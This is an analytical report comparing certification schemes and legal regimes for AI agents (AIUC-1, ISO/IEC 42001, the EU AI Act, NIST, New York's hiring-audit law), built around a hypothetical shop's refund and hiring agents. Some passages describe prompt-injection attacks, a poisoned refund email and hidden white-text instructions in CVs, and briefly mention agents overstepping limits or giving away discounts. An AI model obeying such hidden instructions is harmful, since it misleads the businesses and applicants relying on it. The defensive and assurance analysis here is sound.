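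An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months, with tests at least every three months and a full audit each year, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. *AIUC-1 Explained*, from Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, reports that AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for a failed quarterly test.

Changes between tests are mostly the vendor's responsibility. The standard requires the vendor to decide which changes need formal approval, including a new model or a material change to the instructions, and to test them internally before release. It does not require an outside test at that point. However, in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends reassessing whatever is affected when an agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions change. The shop could require this in its contract with the vendor.

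### ISO/IEC 42001 and its chain of accreditation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor checks whether the vendor has policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for finding and treating risks, and whether its staff follow them. The standard does not require the auditor to test a particular agent by attacking it.

*ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a personal guide to the standard (shashankvaidya99, 2026), describes a process in which the auditor first reviews documents and then checks how the organisation applies them. A panel that did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a partial audit in each of the two years between full audits. An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for a shorter period and involves more frequent tests, which suits a product that may change every fortnight.

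ISO/IEC 42001 has stronger arrangements for checking the certifier. ISO/IEC (2025) first published a companion standard in July 2025 for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* summarises this standard, which covers matters such as competence and impartiality and adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A national accreditation body can assess a certifier against these rules.

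BSI, a British standards and certification company, illustrates the difference because it works under both schemes. American, Dutch and British accreditation bodies have accredited it to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. For AIUC-1, AIUC accredits BSI, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a narrower job, auditing operational controls. If BSI did poor work under ISO/IEC 42001, a body with no stake in the standard's sales could withdraw its accreditation, though its auditors may be equally competent under both schemes.

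Accreditation does not solve the problem of scope. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* explains that the organisation itself defines the management system under audit. A vendor could therefore include the team that builds its sales chatbot but leave out the team that builds its refund agent. Sigman regards the two certificates as complementary, and they are if both scopes include the same agent. Schellman sells audits under both schemes, so it has a commercial reason to recommend both.

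### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), which published MAESTRO, runs the STAR Registry, where buyers can look up evidence about a cloud provider's security. Some entries are providers' own assessments and others rest on outside audits. STAR for AI extends the registry to AI, using a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* shows what an audit against that catalogue involves. One control requires independent assessments that follow a risk-based plan and respond to significant changes. To check it, the auditor reads the plan, judges whether the riskier components get suitable assessments, and verifies the results, including those of functionality, performance and security tests. For the refund agent, the auditor might confirm that the plan covers the payment tool and that somebody tested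 the tool after the model last changed, but would not have to send the agent a poisoned email.

According to dennisahking's *Agentic AI gets a trust mark. Does it mean anything?*, CSA added AIUC-1 to the registry in June 2026. This makes certified vendors easier to find, and a searchable entry is harder to fake than a badge on a sales page, but it does not add a test. A buyer who finds a vendor in the registry still has to check whether the entry is based on the vendor's own answers, a management-system audit or an AIUC-1 certificate.

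### Agent Certified's single score

Agent Certified, a self-published scheme, combines seven weighted dimensions into a score from 0 to 100 and places the result in one of five tiers. Such a composite score has the form

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇s₇,

where each *s* is a dimension's score out of 100 and the weights *w* add up to 1.

Suppose a refund agent scores 90 on six dimensions but only 20 on security, because it usually follows hidden instructions. The weights below are invented.

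| Weight of security | Total score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 83 |
| 20% | 76 |
| 30% | 69 |

If the top tier began at 80, the agent would reach it only under the lightest weight. No weight in the table produces a score that looks alarming. A scheme can prevent this by setting a minimum for each dimension. Either way, a buyer should ask for all seven scores instead of the total.

The more basic problem is that the weights come from the score's publisher. An outside body could support them by showing that assessors agree and that agents that score well fail less often, the two checks any risk score needs. Without that support, the score reflects its publisher's priorities, even though it is reported to two digits. Because the score is self-published, it also lacks the separate accreditor that ISO/IEC 42001 certification has between publisher and buyer.

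AgentCertified, a competitor of AIUC-1, argues that the standard lacks several duties that European law places on organisations that use AI: transparency towards users, the design of human oversight, due diligence and assessments of the effect on fundamental rights. The July 2026 text does not contain a rights assessment, but it requires vendors to tell users that they are dealing with an AI and to investigate their model suppliers, and it has an optional requirement on human intervention. Meeting these requirements would not prove compliance with the law, but calling all four duties absent overstates the gap.

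### Evidence from a running agent

A certificate reflects what someone examined before issuing it. The Linux Foundation's TRACE standard concerns runtime evidence, the records a system produces while it works. These records could help a shop check whether the agent that paid a refund on Tuesday had the same instructions and permissions as the one that passed the test in March.

AIUC-1 requires logs of inputs, processing steps and outputs. Recording the full chain of tool calls, approvals and work passed to other agents is optional, as is protection that reveals tampering, though both would make the logs more useful as evidence.

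A common method of revealing tampering gives each record a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Here *rₙ* is the record and *H* is a function whose result changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single character of its input. If a vendor deletes the record of a $190 refund, the next fingerprint no longer matches. The vendor could hide the deletion by recalculating every later fingerprint, so the shop or another outsider needs to keep copies of recent ones.

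This protects a record after the system has written it. It cannot prove that the system recorded every refund, although the shop could compare the log with the payment provider's statement. It also cannot prove that a refund was correct, since an intact log might show that the agent read the kettle email and paid without checking the delivery record.

AIUC advises the Financial Stability Board to rely on records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results, and to treat a model's explanation of its reasoning as unverified, because it may not match the steps the model actually took. This seems sensible for refunds, where a record showing that the agent never opened the delivery file is stronger evidence than the agent's statement that "the customer qualified under the policy."

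Runtime evidence would be most useful alongside a certificate. If each record included a fingerprint of the agent's instructions and permissions, the shop could see what day they first differed from the version AIUC tested. Changes to a rented model could still go unnoticed, since the vendor may know only the model's name.

### Who writes, tests, certifies and insures

Zeltser objects to AIUC-1 mainly because of its incentives. The vendor chooses the scope and the auditor, so it can replace an auditor it finds too strict. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available, and it earns more if more vendors succeed.

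Zeltser traces the problem of vendors choosing their own auditors to SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's general security controls. Audit firms compete for repeat SOC 2 business, and some have promised a "fast and easy" process. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers also depend on fees from the companies they audit.

AIUC's combination of roles is more unusual. Sigman's account adds a role to those Zeltser lists, because AIUC's team helps close the gaps before AIUC tests the result. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers of management systems from consulting on those systems, so that they don't judge their own advice. AIUC isn't breaking this rule, because AIUC-1 is a different kind of scheme, but the reason for the rule still applies. In AIUC's favour, an outside auditor reviews the controls, and a company that knows how agents fail is probably good at fixing them.

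Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a real difference, since rating agencies did not have to pay when bonds they had rated highly defaulted.

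The strength of the reply depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. By this account, AIUC designs and prices the policies, a licensed partner pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on low losses. This is uncertain because Mindgard sells related services and its account is second-hand. If the account is right, AIUC has less at stake than the phrase "hit directly" suggests.

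In a hypothetical case, a vendor pays $100,000 a year for a policy that would pay out $500,000. AIUC receives a $20,000 commission, plus a $10,000 bonus if there is no claim. Suppose that certifying the vendor's agent without fixing a known weakness raises the chance of a claim from 2% to 6%.

| Party | Expected cost of the extra 4% risk |
|---|---|
| Insurer that pays the claim | 0.04 × $500,000 = $20,000 |
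| AIUC, through its bonus | 0.04 × $10,000 = $400 |

AIUC would risk $400 to keep a $20,000 commission. The calculation leaves out AIUC's strongest reason to be careful: an insurer facing heavy losses could demand stricter tests or end the partnership. AIUC might then lose its whole insurance business over a few large claims. That pressure is real but slow, because it builds only after agents have failed and customers have filed claims.

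AIUC's exposure to losses is also incomplete. Mindgard describes the insurance as a separate product that companies may buy after certification. If an agent's vendor doesn't buy a policy, AIUC faces no claims over that agent. An insured loss affects AIUC only if it falls on the policyholder. For example, if the refund agent leaks a customer's address and she never finds out how a stranger got it, nobody files a claim.

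In its filing, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could produce "correlated false confidence". For example, if AIUC's tests missed one style of hidden instruction, every certified agent might share the weakness.

### Evidence that bears on the dispute

Public information about certified agents does not show whether AIUC is lenient. Limebear gives the number of tests that ElevenLabs' agents went through but not the number they failed. The 5,835 tests covered 14 categories, an average of about 417 per category. If the tests were independent, no failures in 417 would support a claim of a failure rate below about 0.7%, while 42 failures would mean a rate of about 10%.

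ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026), a record of changes to the company's published terms, notes that Cursor, which makes a coding agent, began listing AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in August 2026 and offers certificates and reports on request. This lets a prospective customer examine one vendor closely, but a researcher comparing fifty would have to persuade each to share its report and agree to publication.

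Fast certification may reflect shallow scrutiny or the reuse of features that a platform already provides. Limebear reports that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its voice agent in four weeks and that configuring the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. Customers who build on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. If the platform already encrypts data and keeps logs, each customer doesn't need to build those features again. However, the requirements met by the platform provide little evidence about a customer's own instructions and refund limits, which no platform can settle in advance.

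Better evidence would include the share of applicants that AIUC refuses, the share of certified agents that fail a quarterly test, and what happens to the certificates of agents that fail. A low refusal rate alone would be ambiguous, because AIUC helps applicants fix their agents first. The retest failure rate would be more informative, particularly if AIUC also reported how long each vendor took to fix the problem.

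Claims and incidents would test the founders' reply, but their small numbers would limit what they could show. If AIUC insured 20 agents, each with a 2% yearly chance of a claim, there would be a 67% chance of a year without claims. If each agent's risk were three times as high, that chance would still be 29%. A comparison with uncertified agents would also have to allow for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

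### What the shop could infer

In its filing, AIUC distinguishes certification, which shows that something meets set criteria, from assessment, which examines whether the controls suit a particular use and work there. AIUC adds that neither guarantees safety. The shop can apply the same caution to anything the refund agent's vendor might offer.

| Evidence from the vendor | What the shop could infer | What it could not infer |
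|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 certificate | An auditor reviewed safeguards for the agent in scope, and AIUC tested it | The share of attacks that succeed, or that the agent is safe with the shop's own instructions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor manages AI risks through a working process in the part of the business under audit | That anyone attacked this agent |
| STAR Registry entry | The vendor has put an assessment on record | How the agent behaves, unless the entry rests on tests |
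| Agent Certified score | Where the agent stands on the publisher's own scale | That a higher score means fewer wrong refunds |
| Runtime records | What the agent did in use, if the records are complete | That its decisions were correct |

The AIUC-1 report would be the most useful document for the shop because it is the most likely to contain results for the agent itself. The shop should use it to check the tools and model version in scope, the acceptance criteria, the number of failures, and whether the vendor included the optional human-approval step. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

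The shop would then need to test the agent with its own refund policy, customer notes and payment provider. AIUC agrees that a provider's certificate cannot show whether a customer has configured an agent properly. If the certified version had no payment tool, the shop should treat the agent's refund handling as untested.

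## How jurisdictions classify and assess agents

A vendor can choose whether to apply for a certificate, but it must comply with any law that covers its agent. Legal regimes differ in what triggers a duty, who assesses the agent, what criteria the assessor uses, and whether other countries accept the result.

How an agent is classified depends largely on what it is for. Suppose the shop runs a second agent on the same rented model to read applications for warehouse jobs, rank the applicants, book interviews and email rejections. Technically it differs from the refund agent only in its instructions and tools.

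| Regime | What triggers a duty | Who assesses | Against what | Standing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The agent's intended use | Usually the provider; an outside body in some cases | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness, among other requirements | Counts in every EU country, but not automatically elsewhere |
| NIST's work on agents | Nothing, because it is voluntary | Whoever adopts it | Guidelines without pass marks | No certificate to recognise |
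| New York City's Local Law 144 | Use of an automated tool in hiring | An independent auditor | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | None |
| Singapore's framework | Nothing, because it is guidance | The organisation itself | Recommended practice | No certificate to recognise |
| China's TC260 framework | Nothing by itself | Whoever adopts it | Risks sorted by source | No certificate to recognise |
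| ITU focus group | Nothing so far | Nobody so far | No standard yet | Could feed into an international standard |

### The EU classifies by use

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use can fall within one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to credit.

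*AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies nine kinds of agent under the EU AI Act. A shop's customer-service agent that processes refunds is subject only to the transparency duties of Article 50, so the shop must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, however its provider describes the technology. Its provider needs risk management, logs, human oversight, documentation and a conformity assessment.

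Adding a task can make an agent high-risk. If the refund agent also decided which customers may pay in instalments, it would be judging creditworthiness, which is another Annex III use. Article 6(3), however, exempts narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk. An agent that only booked interviews for applicants a recruiter had already chosen might qualify. The hiring agent would not, because it profiles people, which the exemption never covers.

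Besides the Act, both agents fall under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, because they handle personal data. Article 22 restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, which is a problem for an agent that emails rejections before any recruiter has looked at the applications.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The earlier date applies to Annex III uses such as hiring, and the later one to AI in regulated products.

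### When the shop becomes the provider

Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A shop that merely uses a vendor's agent is a deployer and has fewer duties. But if it buys a customer-service agent and uses it to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes the shop the provider of a high-risk system.

The shop would then need information that only the vendor has. Under a 2026 amendment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, the vendor must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The vendor is exempt from these duties if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use. One sentence in the vendor's terms could thus leave the shop with all the duties and little of the information, although it would also have warned the shop.

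The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 that apply to general-purpose agents. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms is not enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertises its agent builder with a picture of ranked job candidates could not avoid the high-risk classification just by forbidding recruitment uses in its terms.

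### "Appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It gives no percentages, but the provider must state the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use, which in practice lets the provider choose the metric.

That choice can make a poor agent look good. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the shop and 100 of them are suitable.

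| Hiring agent | Suitable applicants shortlisted | Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% |
| Ranks sensibly | 80 of 100 | 120 of 900 | 86% |

The useless agent has the higher accuracy, so a buyer who compared only the accuracy figures would choose the wrong agent, even if both vendors declared them truthfully.

Gardhouse and colleagues object more fundamentally that accuracy presupposes a standard of correctness, which many agent tasks lack. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Hiring has a similar difficulty. The shop can see how the people it hired turned out, but not how the rejected applicants would have done, so a real tester could only estimate the table's figure of "100 suitable applicants".

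The delivery record and the shop's policy usually determine the right answer to a refund request, so accuracy is easier to define for the refund agent than for the shop's other agent. The Act requires a declared accuracy only for the other agent, because Article 15 does not apply to the refund agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues also consider consistency a poor fit for agents, which seems too strong. Article 15 requires consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and this does not rule out reaching the same result by different steps. A hiring agent may read the references before the work history on one run and after it on the next, and still produce the same shortlist.

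They think robustness comes closest to what matters. The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those caused by interacting with people or other systems. For the hiring agent, the obvious test is a CV with a line of white text that tells the agent to rank this applicant first. But if 7% of such CVs succeed, "as resilient as possible" does not settle whether the agent complies. An authority would have to ask what other vendors achieve and how much a stronger defence would cost.

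Gardhouse and colleagues retell a case that shows why one figure may not describe an agent well. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. These are anecdotes about two deployments, but an agent that issues refunds could easily fail in the same way.

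### Self-assessment and the standards that would guide it

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a hiring agent assesses its own system. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. This is a conformity assessment but not a certification, and the agent could go on sale without any outsider having tested it. Notified bodies, which are organisations that EU countries designate to assess products, mainly handle some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment. National market surveillance authorities can investigate the agent after it goes on sale.

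Harmonised standards are meant to specify what the provider should check. Once the EU cites such a standard in its *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing seven main standards for the EU AI Act, with contributions from more than 1,000 experts.

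CEN and CENELEC have made slow progress on the seven standards, which they were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, only the quality management standard had completed its public enquiry by early 2026. The other six, on risk management, oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data and bias, were still working drafts, and the risk management draft had attracted over 400 requests for reconsideration. The standards also depend on one another. For instance, the risk management standard fills in a central step of the quality management standard, so a provider cannot make full use of the quality management standard until both are available.

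*AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the cybersecurity draft already addresses agents, using the example of an email assistant that would be allowed to read messages but not to send or delete them. The paper argues that code outside the language model should enforce such limits, as the payment tool enforces the shop's $200 cap. Most of the drafts are confidential, so some of the paper's expectations for the standards are inferred from the Act. OWASP's Top 10 came too late to influence the cybersecurity draft.

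A provider can comply without harmonised standards if it justifies its own methods. If the standards were not ready by December 2027, the hiring agent's vendor would have to choose its own tests and thresholds and defend them to an authority that has no agreed thresholds either.

### Does the Act fit agents?

*Mind The Gap* calls the EU AI Act's reliance on a static "intended purpose" its foundational flaw, because agents reach goals in ways nobody programmed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues almost the opposite, that the Act can cover agents without mentioning them because it classifies systems by use. It says a provider's first job is to list everything its agent does, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

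The second view is more convincing for the shop's two agents. A refund agent that settles a complaint in an unexpected way is still settling complaints, and a hiring agent that ranks people by an unusual method is still ranking people. The objection is stronger for general-purpose platforms, because their makers cannot know what customers will build. The Commission's draft guidelines reduce that problem, but a provider still has to guess which uses an authority will consider foreseeable.

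*Mind The Gap* also objects to the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy", arguing that an agent's autonomy is not a level or a slider. But an organisation can adjust how much freedom it allows an agent. If the shop set the refund cap to zero, a person would have to approve every payment.

Agents can also change in use, which is a harder problem. Suppose the hiring agent keeps notes on which applicants recruiters liked, and over several months it begins to favour people from one town. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in advance, but that exemption would not cover this unplanned change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced.

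The word "untraceably" matters because the conclusion still allows agents with memory, provided someone monitors it. A vendor could, for example, save each version of the agent's notes and regularly run the agent on a fixed set of applications. If the rankings changed, the vendor could find out when and restore an earlier version.

Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic about the Act as a whole. They argue that it assumes systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined roles for the companies involved. The refund agent doesn't fully fit the last assumption, since the model's developer, the agent's vendor and the shop each control part of its behaviour. But the makers of parts for many ordinary products also each control part of how the product behaves, and the amended Article 25 at least requires some of the companies behind the agent to share what they know.

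As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and its help desk described its views as "only preliminary". It did confirm that the AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities are "particularly relevant" to agents. These bans apply whatever a system's risk class, so a refund agent that exploited elderly customers' confusion to talk them out of valid claims could break the law even if it wasn't classified as high-risk.

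### What NIST has delivered

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's risk classes. The main federal work on agent standards, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, is voluntary. Launched in February 2026, it supports industry-led standards and open protocols that let agents work together, and it includes research on agent security and identity. At the launch, NIST promised research, guidelines and other deliverables "in the months ahead".

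By November 2026, the initiative and related NIST projects had reached the following stages.

| Work | Latest step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent security | Request for comments, early 2026 | NIST has summarised the responses |
| Agent identity | Ten design tenets, 27 October 2026 | Practice guide still to come |
| Incidents during training and evaluation | Ten practices, October 2026 | Published, voluntary |
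| Incidents with agents more generally | Road map | Planned |
| Taxonomy of attacks on AI | New edition, 9 November 2026 | Draft |
| Security controls for single and multiple agents | Project page, 20 October 2026 | Proposed use cases |

Work on agent identity is the furthest along of the items that would help the shop. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out principles for a system that tracks which agent is acting and what it may do. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. More than 600 responses to an earlier concept paper shaped the tenets.

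Under this approach, the refund agent would no longer log in to the payment provider with the supervisor's password. It would have its own credential, which expires, say, every hour and works only for refunds under the cap. An attacker who stole that credential could use it only until it expired, and the log would show whether the agent or the supervisor had issued a refund.

The tenets also address the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its own rights on the attacker's behalf. The kettle email is an attack of this kind. Biometric Update reports that stopping such attacks takes several tenets together, including minimal access and access decisions made by fixed rules. But a $190 refund is within the agent's permissions, and identity controls can confirm only that the right agent made the payment and was allowed to, not that the kettle was cracked. The shop would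 also need a rule that checks the delivery record before the payment tool releases the money. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards do not fully meet every tenet.

The other sources are less useful to the shop. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps for developers whose agents break out of their limits while frontier models are being trained or tested, which the shop doesn't do. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* includes plans for broader guidance on incidents with autonomous agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the US government's catalogue of security controls to AI. Its proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents, but the only draft available in October 2026 was an outline for predictive AI, which would cover a sales forecast but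 not a refund agent. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, provides common terms for attacks, which are meant to serve as groundwork for later standards.

The title of the controls project reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was renamed for the same reason. NIST has not changed its older documents, so "AI agent" and "SI agent" mean the same thing across its publications.

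None of this work assigns the refund agent or the hiring agent to a risk class, sets a pass mark for either, or leads to a certificate. NIST treats the two alike because it classifies agents by how they operate and connect, with little regard for what they are used for. A buyer could still write the tenets into a contract, which would make them binding on that vendor.

### American audit laws

Some American states have gone further, but their laws apply to different companies. Illinois's SB 315 is an audit law for frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The shop rents its model, so neither of its agents makes it a frontier developer. An audit of the model's developer might reassure the shop about how that company manages severe risks, but it would not cover the shop's refund policy or how its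 hiring agent ranks people.

The EU makes a similar distinction. The AI Act has separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet them. The code requires tests of models as part of agents with tools. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the four risks that every such developer must assess are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer can pass all of these assessments with a model that performs badly at routine tasks such as handling refunds.

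For the hiring agent, the more relevant American rule is a city's. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group.

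If the hiring agent advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 48 of 200 women (24%), the impact ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 still meets the audit requirement, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

New York's law is stricter than the EU's in requiring an independent auditor to calculate the impact ratio, but it requires much less in other respects. The audit does not cover robustness, and an agent that follows instructions hidden in CVs could have a perfect impact ratio if men and women hide them equally often.

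### Singapore, China and the ITU

IMDA designed Singapore's framework for agents from the start. It is advisory, so neither of the shop's agents triggers a legal duty under it, and the shop judges for itself whether it has done enough. The framework's attention to reversibility is more helpful for the hiring agent than a risk class would be. The shop can correct a ranking until it emails the applicants, but it cannot unsend a rejection, so a sensible place for human approval is just before the emails go out. The EU's rules would require human oversight of the hiring agent but leave the shop to work out where in the process to put it.

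In China, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework sorts risks by source. If a shop's hiring agent turned down qualified women, an assessor following the framework would ask whether the bias came from the model's training or from the way the shop used the model. Sorting by source helps in deciding who should fix the fault, but it is less useful for comparison with the EU, where the first step is to establish that the agent is being used for hiring, and the origin of any bias is considered later.

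The AI Act requires risk assessment, but NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and TC260's framework is not itself a law. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that all three "mandate" risk assessment, but the difference matters to a vendor deciding which to follow first.

International work is at an earlier stage. On 9 July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, launched a focus group on trust in agents. A focus group gathers experts before any formal standard exists (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). This group's task is to develop frameworks for agents that people can recognise as agents, that stay within limits and that answer to the people they act for. The ITU is worried about agents that impersonate people or make decisions nobody authorised. This overlaps with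 NIST's work on identity, so the two could produce compatible or competing rules. Neither addresses whether a decision, such as a rejection, was fair.

### What mutual recognition would require

Under a mutual recognition agreement, two countries accept each other's conformity assessments. Usually each side keeps its own rules, so a laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's requirements, and the importing country accepts the report without repeating the test. The EU and the United States have had such an agreement since 1998 for telecommunications equipment and other products. A more ambitious agreement treats the two sets of rules as equivalent, so that a product approved under one needs no assessment under the other.

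Under Article 39 of the AI Act, the EU can authorise assessment bodies in a country with which it has an agreement to do the work of notified bodies. Such an agreement would hardly help with a hiring agent, because the provider does its own assessment and can do it as well in New York or Singapore as in Paris. It would save more effort for an agent inside a medical device, which may need assessment by a notified body.

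Equivalence is much further off. The EU would have to determine that a foreign rule serves the same function as its own, and even good voluntary guidance does not. New York's bias audit is mandatory but covers only sex and race or ethnicity, while EU law also prohibits employment discrimination by age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. An agent that ranked everyone over 55 last could still get an excellent result in the New York audit. The EU AI Act still applies if a New York vendor's agent ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in Dublin, because it covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

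Countries would not strictly need a shared threshold if their assessors exchanged evidence as well as verdicts. If one country accepts an attack success rate of up to 5% and another only up to 1%, both with 95% confidence, the first needs 59 hidden-instruction tests without a successful attack and the second needs 299.

| What the first country's laboratory sends | What the second country can conclude |
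|---|---|
| "Pass" | At most 5%, if it knows the first country's rule |
| 59 tests, no successful attack | At most 5%; another 240 clean tests would be enough |
| 299 tests, no successful attack | At most 1%, so the agent meets its own limit too |

This works only if the second country trusts the tests. It would need to know which attacks the laboratory used, in which languages, and what counted as a success. It would also want the laboratory to be accredited. The joint exercises by national institutes could help with the methods. Both countries would also have to identify the agent in the same way, by its model, instructions, tools and permissions, to be sure the report covers the version the vendor exports.

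The countries would then need a way to notify each other of problems. A laboratory that withdraws its report after the vendor changes the model has to tell every authority that relied on it, ideally within days. Recognition agreements for radio equipment can work with slower notice because a radio rarely changes after it leaves the factory, whereas the refund agent's instructions might change every two weeks.

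## Where the frameworks overlap and where they leave gaps

A shop comparing two vendors' refund agents has to translate between frameworks if one vendor's audit report uses OWASP's categories and the other's uses Eticas's. A crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's categories to another's, helps with this and also shows which risks appear in many frameworks and which in only a few. But every match is a judgement, and some matches in Eticas's crosswalk to 18 frameworks look wrong.

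### Types of match

A crosswalk pairs each entry from one framework with the entry in another that has the most similar definition, and records how similar the two are. Eticas uses five types of match from SKOS, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for publishing vocabularies. The first four examples come from Galdon Clavell and colleagues, and the last from Eticas's public mapping file as it stood in May 2026.

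| Match | The outside entry, compared with Eticas's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Means the same | Leaks of personal data; IBM's "revealing personal information in output" |
| Close | Is similar enough to replace it for some purposes | Worse outcomes for protected groups; MIT's "unequal performance across groups" |
| Broader | Covers more | Worse outcomes for protected groups; NIST's "harmful bias and homogenization" |
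| Narrower | Covers less | Leaks of personal data; the EU AI Act's provision on confidentiality attacks |
| Related | Has a connection, but neither contains the other | Environmental harm; ISO/IEC 42001's impact assessment |

Under SKOS, if an Eticas risk exactly matches an IBM entry, and that entry exactly matches an MIT entry, then the Eticas risk exactly matches the MIT entry too. The rule doesn't apply to close matches, because small differences add up from one match to the next.

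Frameworks also list different kinds of items. A leaked address is a harm, an impact assessment is an activity, and AIUC-1's "Prevent PII leakage" (personally identifiable information) is a requirement. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say they avoid treating a harm as strictly equivalent to a process control, but they record an exact match between leaks of personal data and the AIUC-1 requirement. In the May file, Eticas marks ISO/IEC 42001's impact assessment as a close match for unequal outcomes between groups but only as related to environmental harm, even though the assessment is a procedure for finding the harm in both cases.

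The file also contradicts itself about bias. It records NIST's bias category as a close match for Eticas's whole bias category, but as narrower than two of the three sub-groups inside it. Eticas may have meant only one aspect of NIST's category each time, since the file labels those aspects "representational" and "systemic", but software that relied on the match types would still get the wrong answer.

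### Eticas's crosswalk to 18 frameworks

The table counts the matches that Galdon Clavell and colleagues report for their eight public categories. A category has a close match if any of its subcategories matches closely or exactly, so 12 close matches for bias do not mean that 12 frameworks cover every kind of bias.

| Eticas category | Close or exact match | Weaker match only | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
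| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Transparency and explainability | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Reliability | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Governance | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

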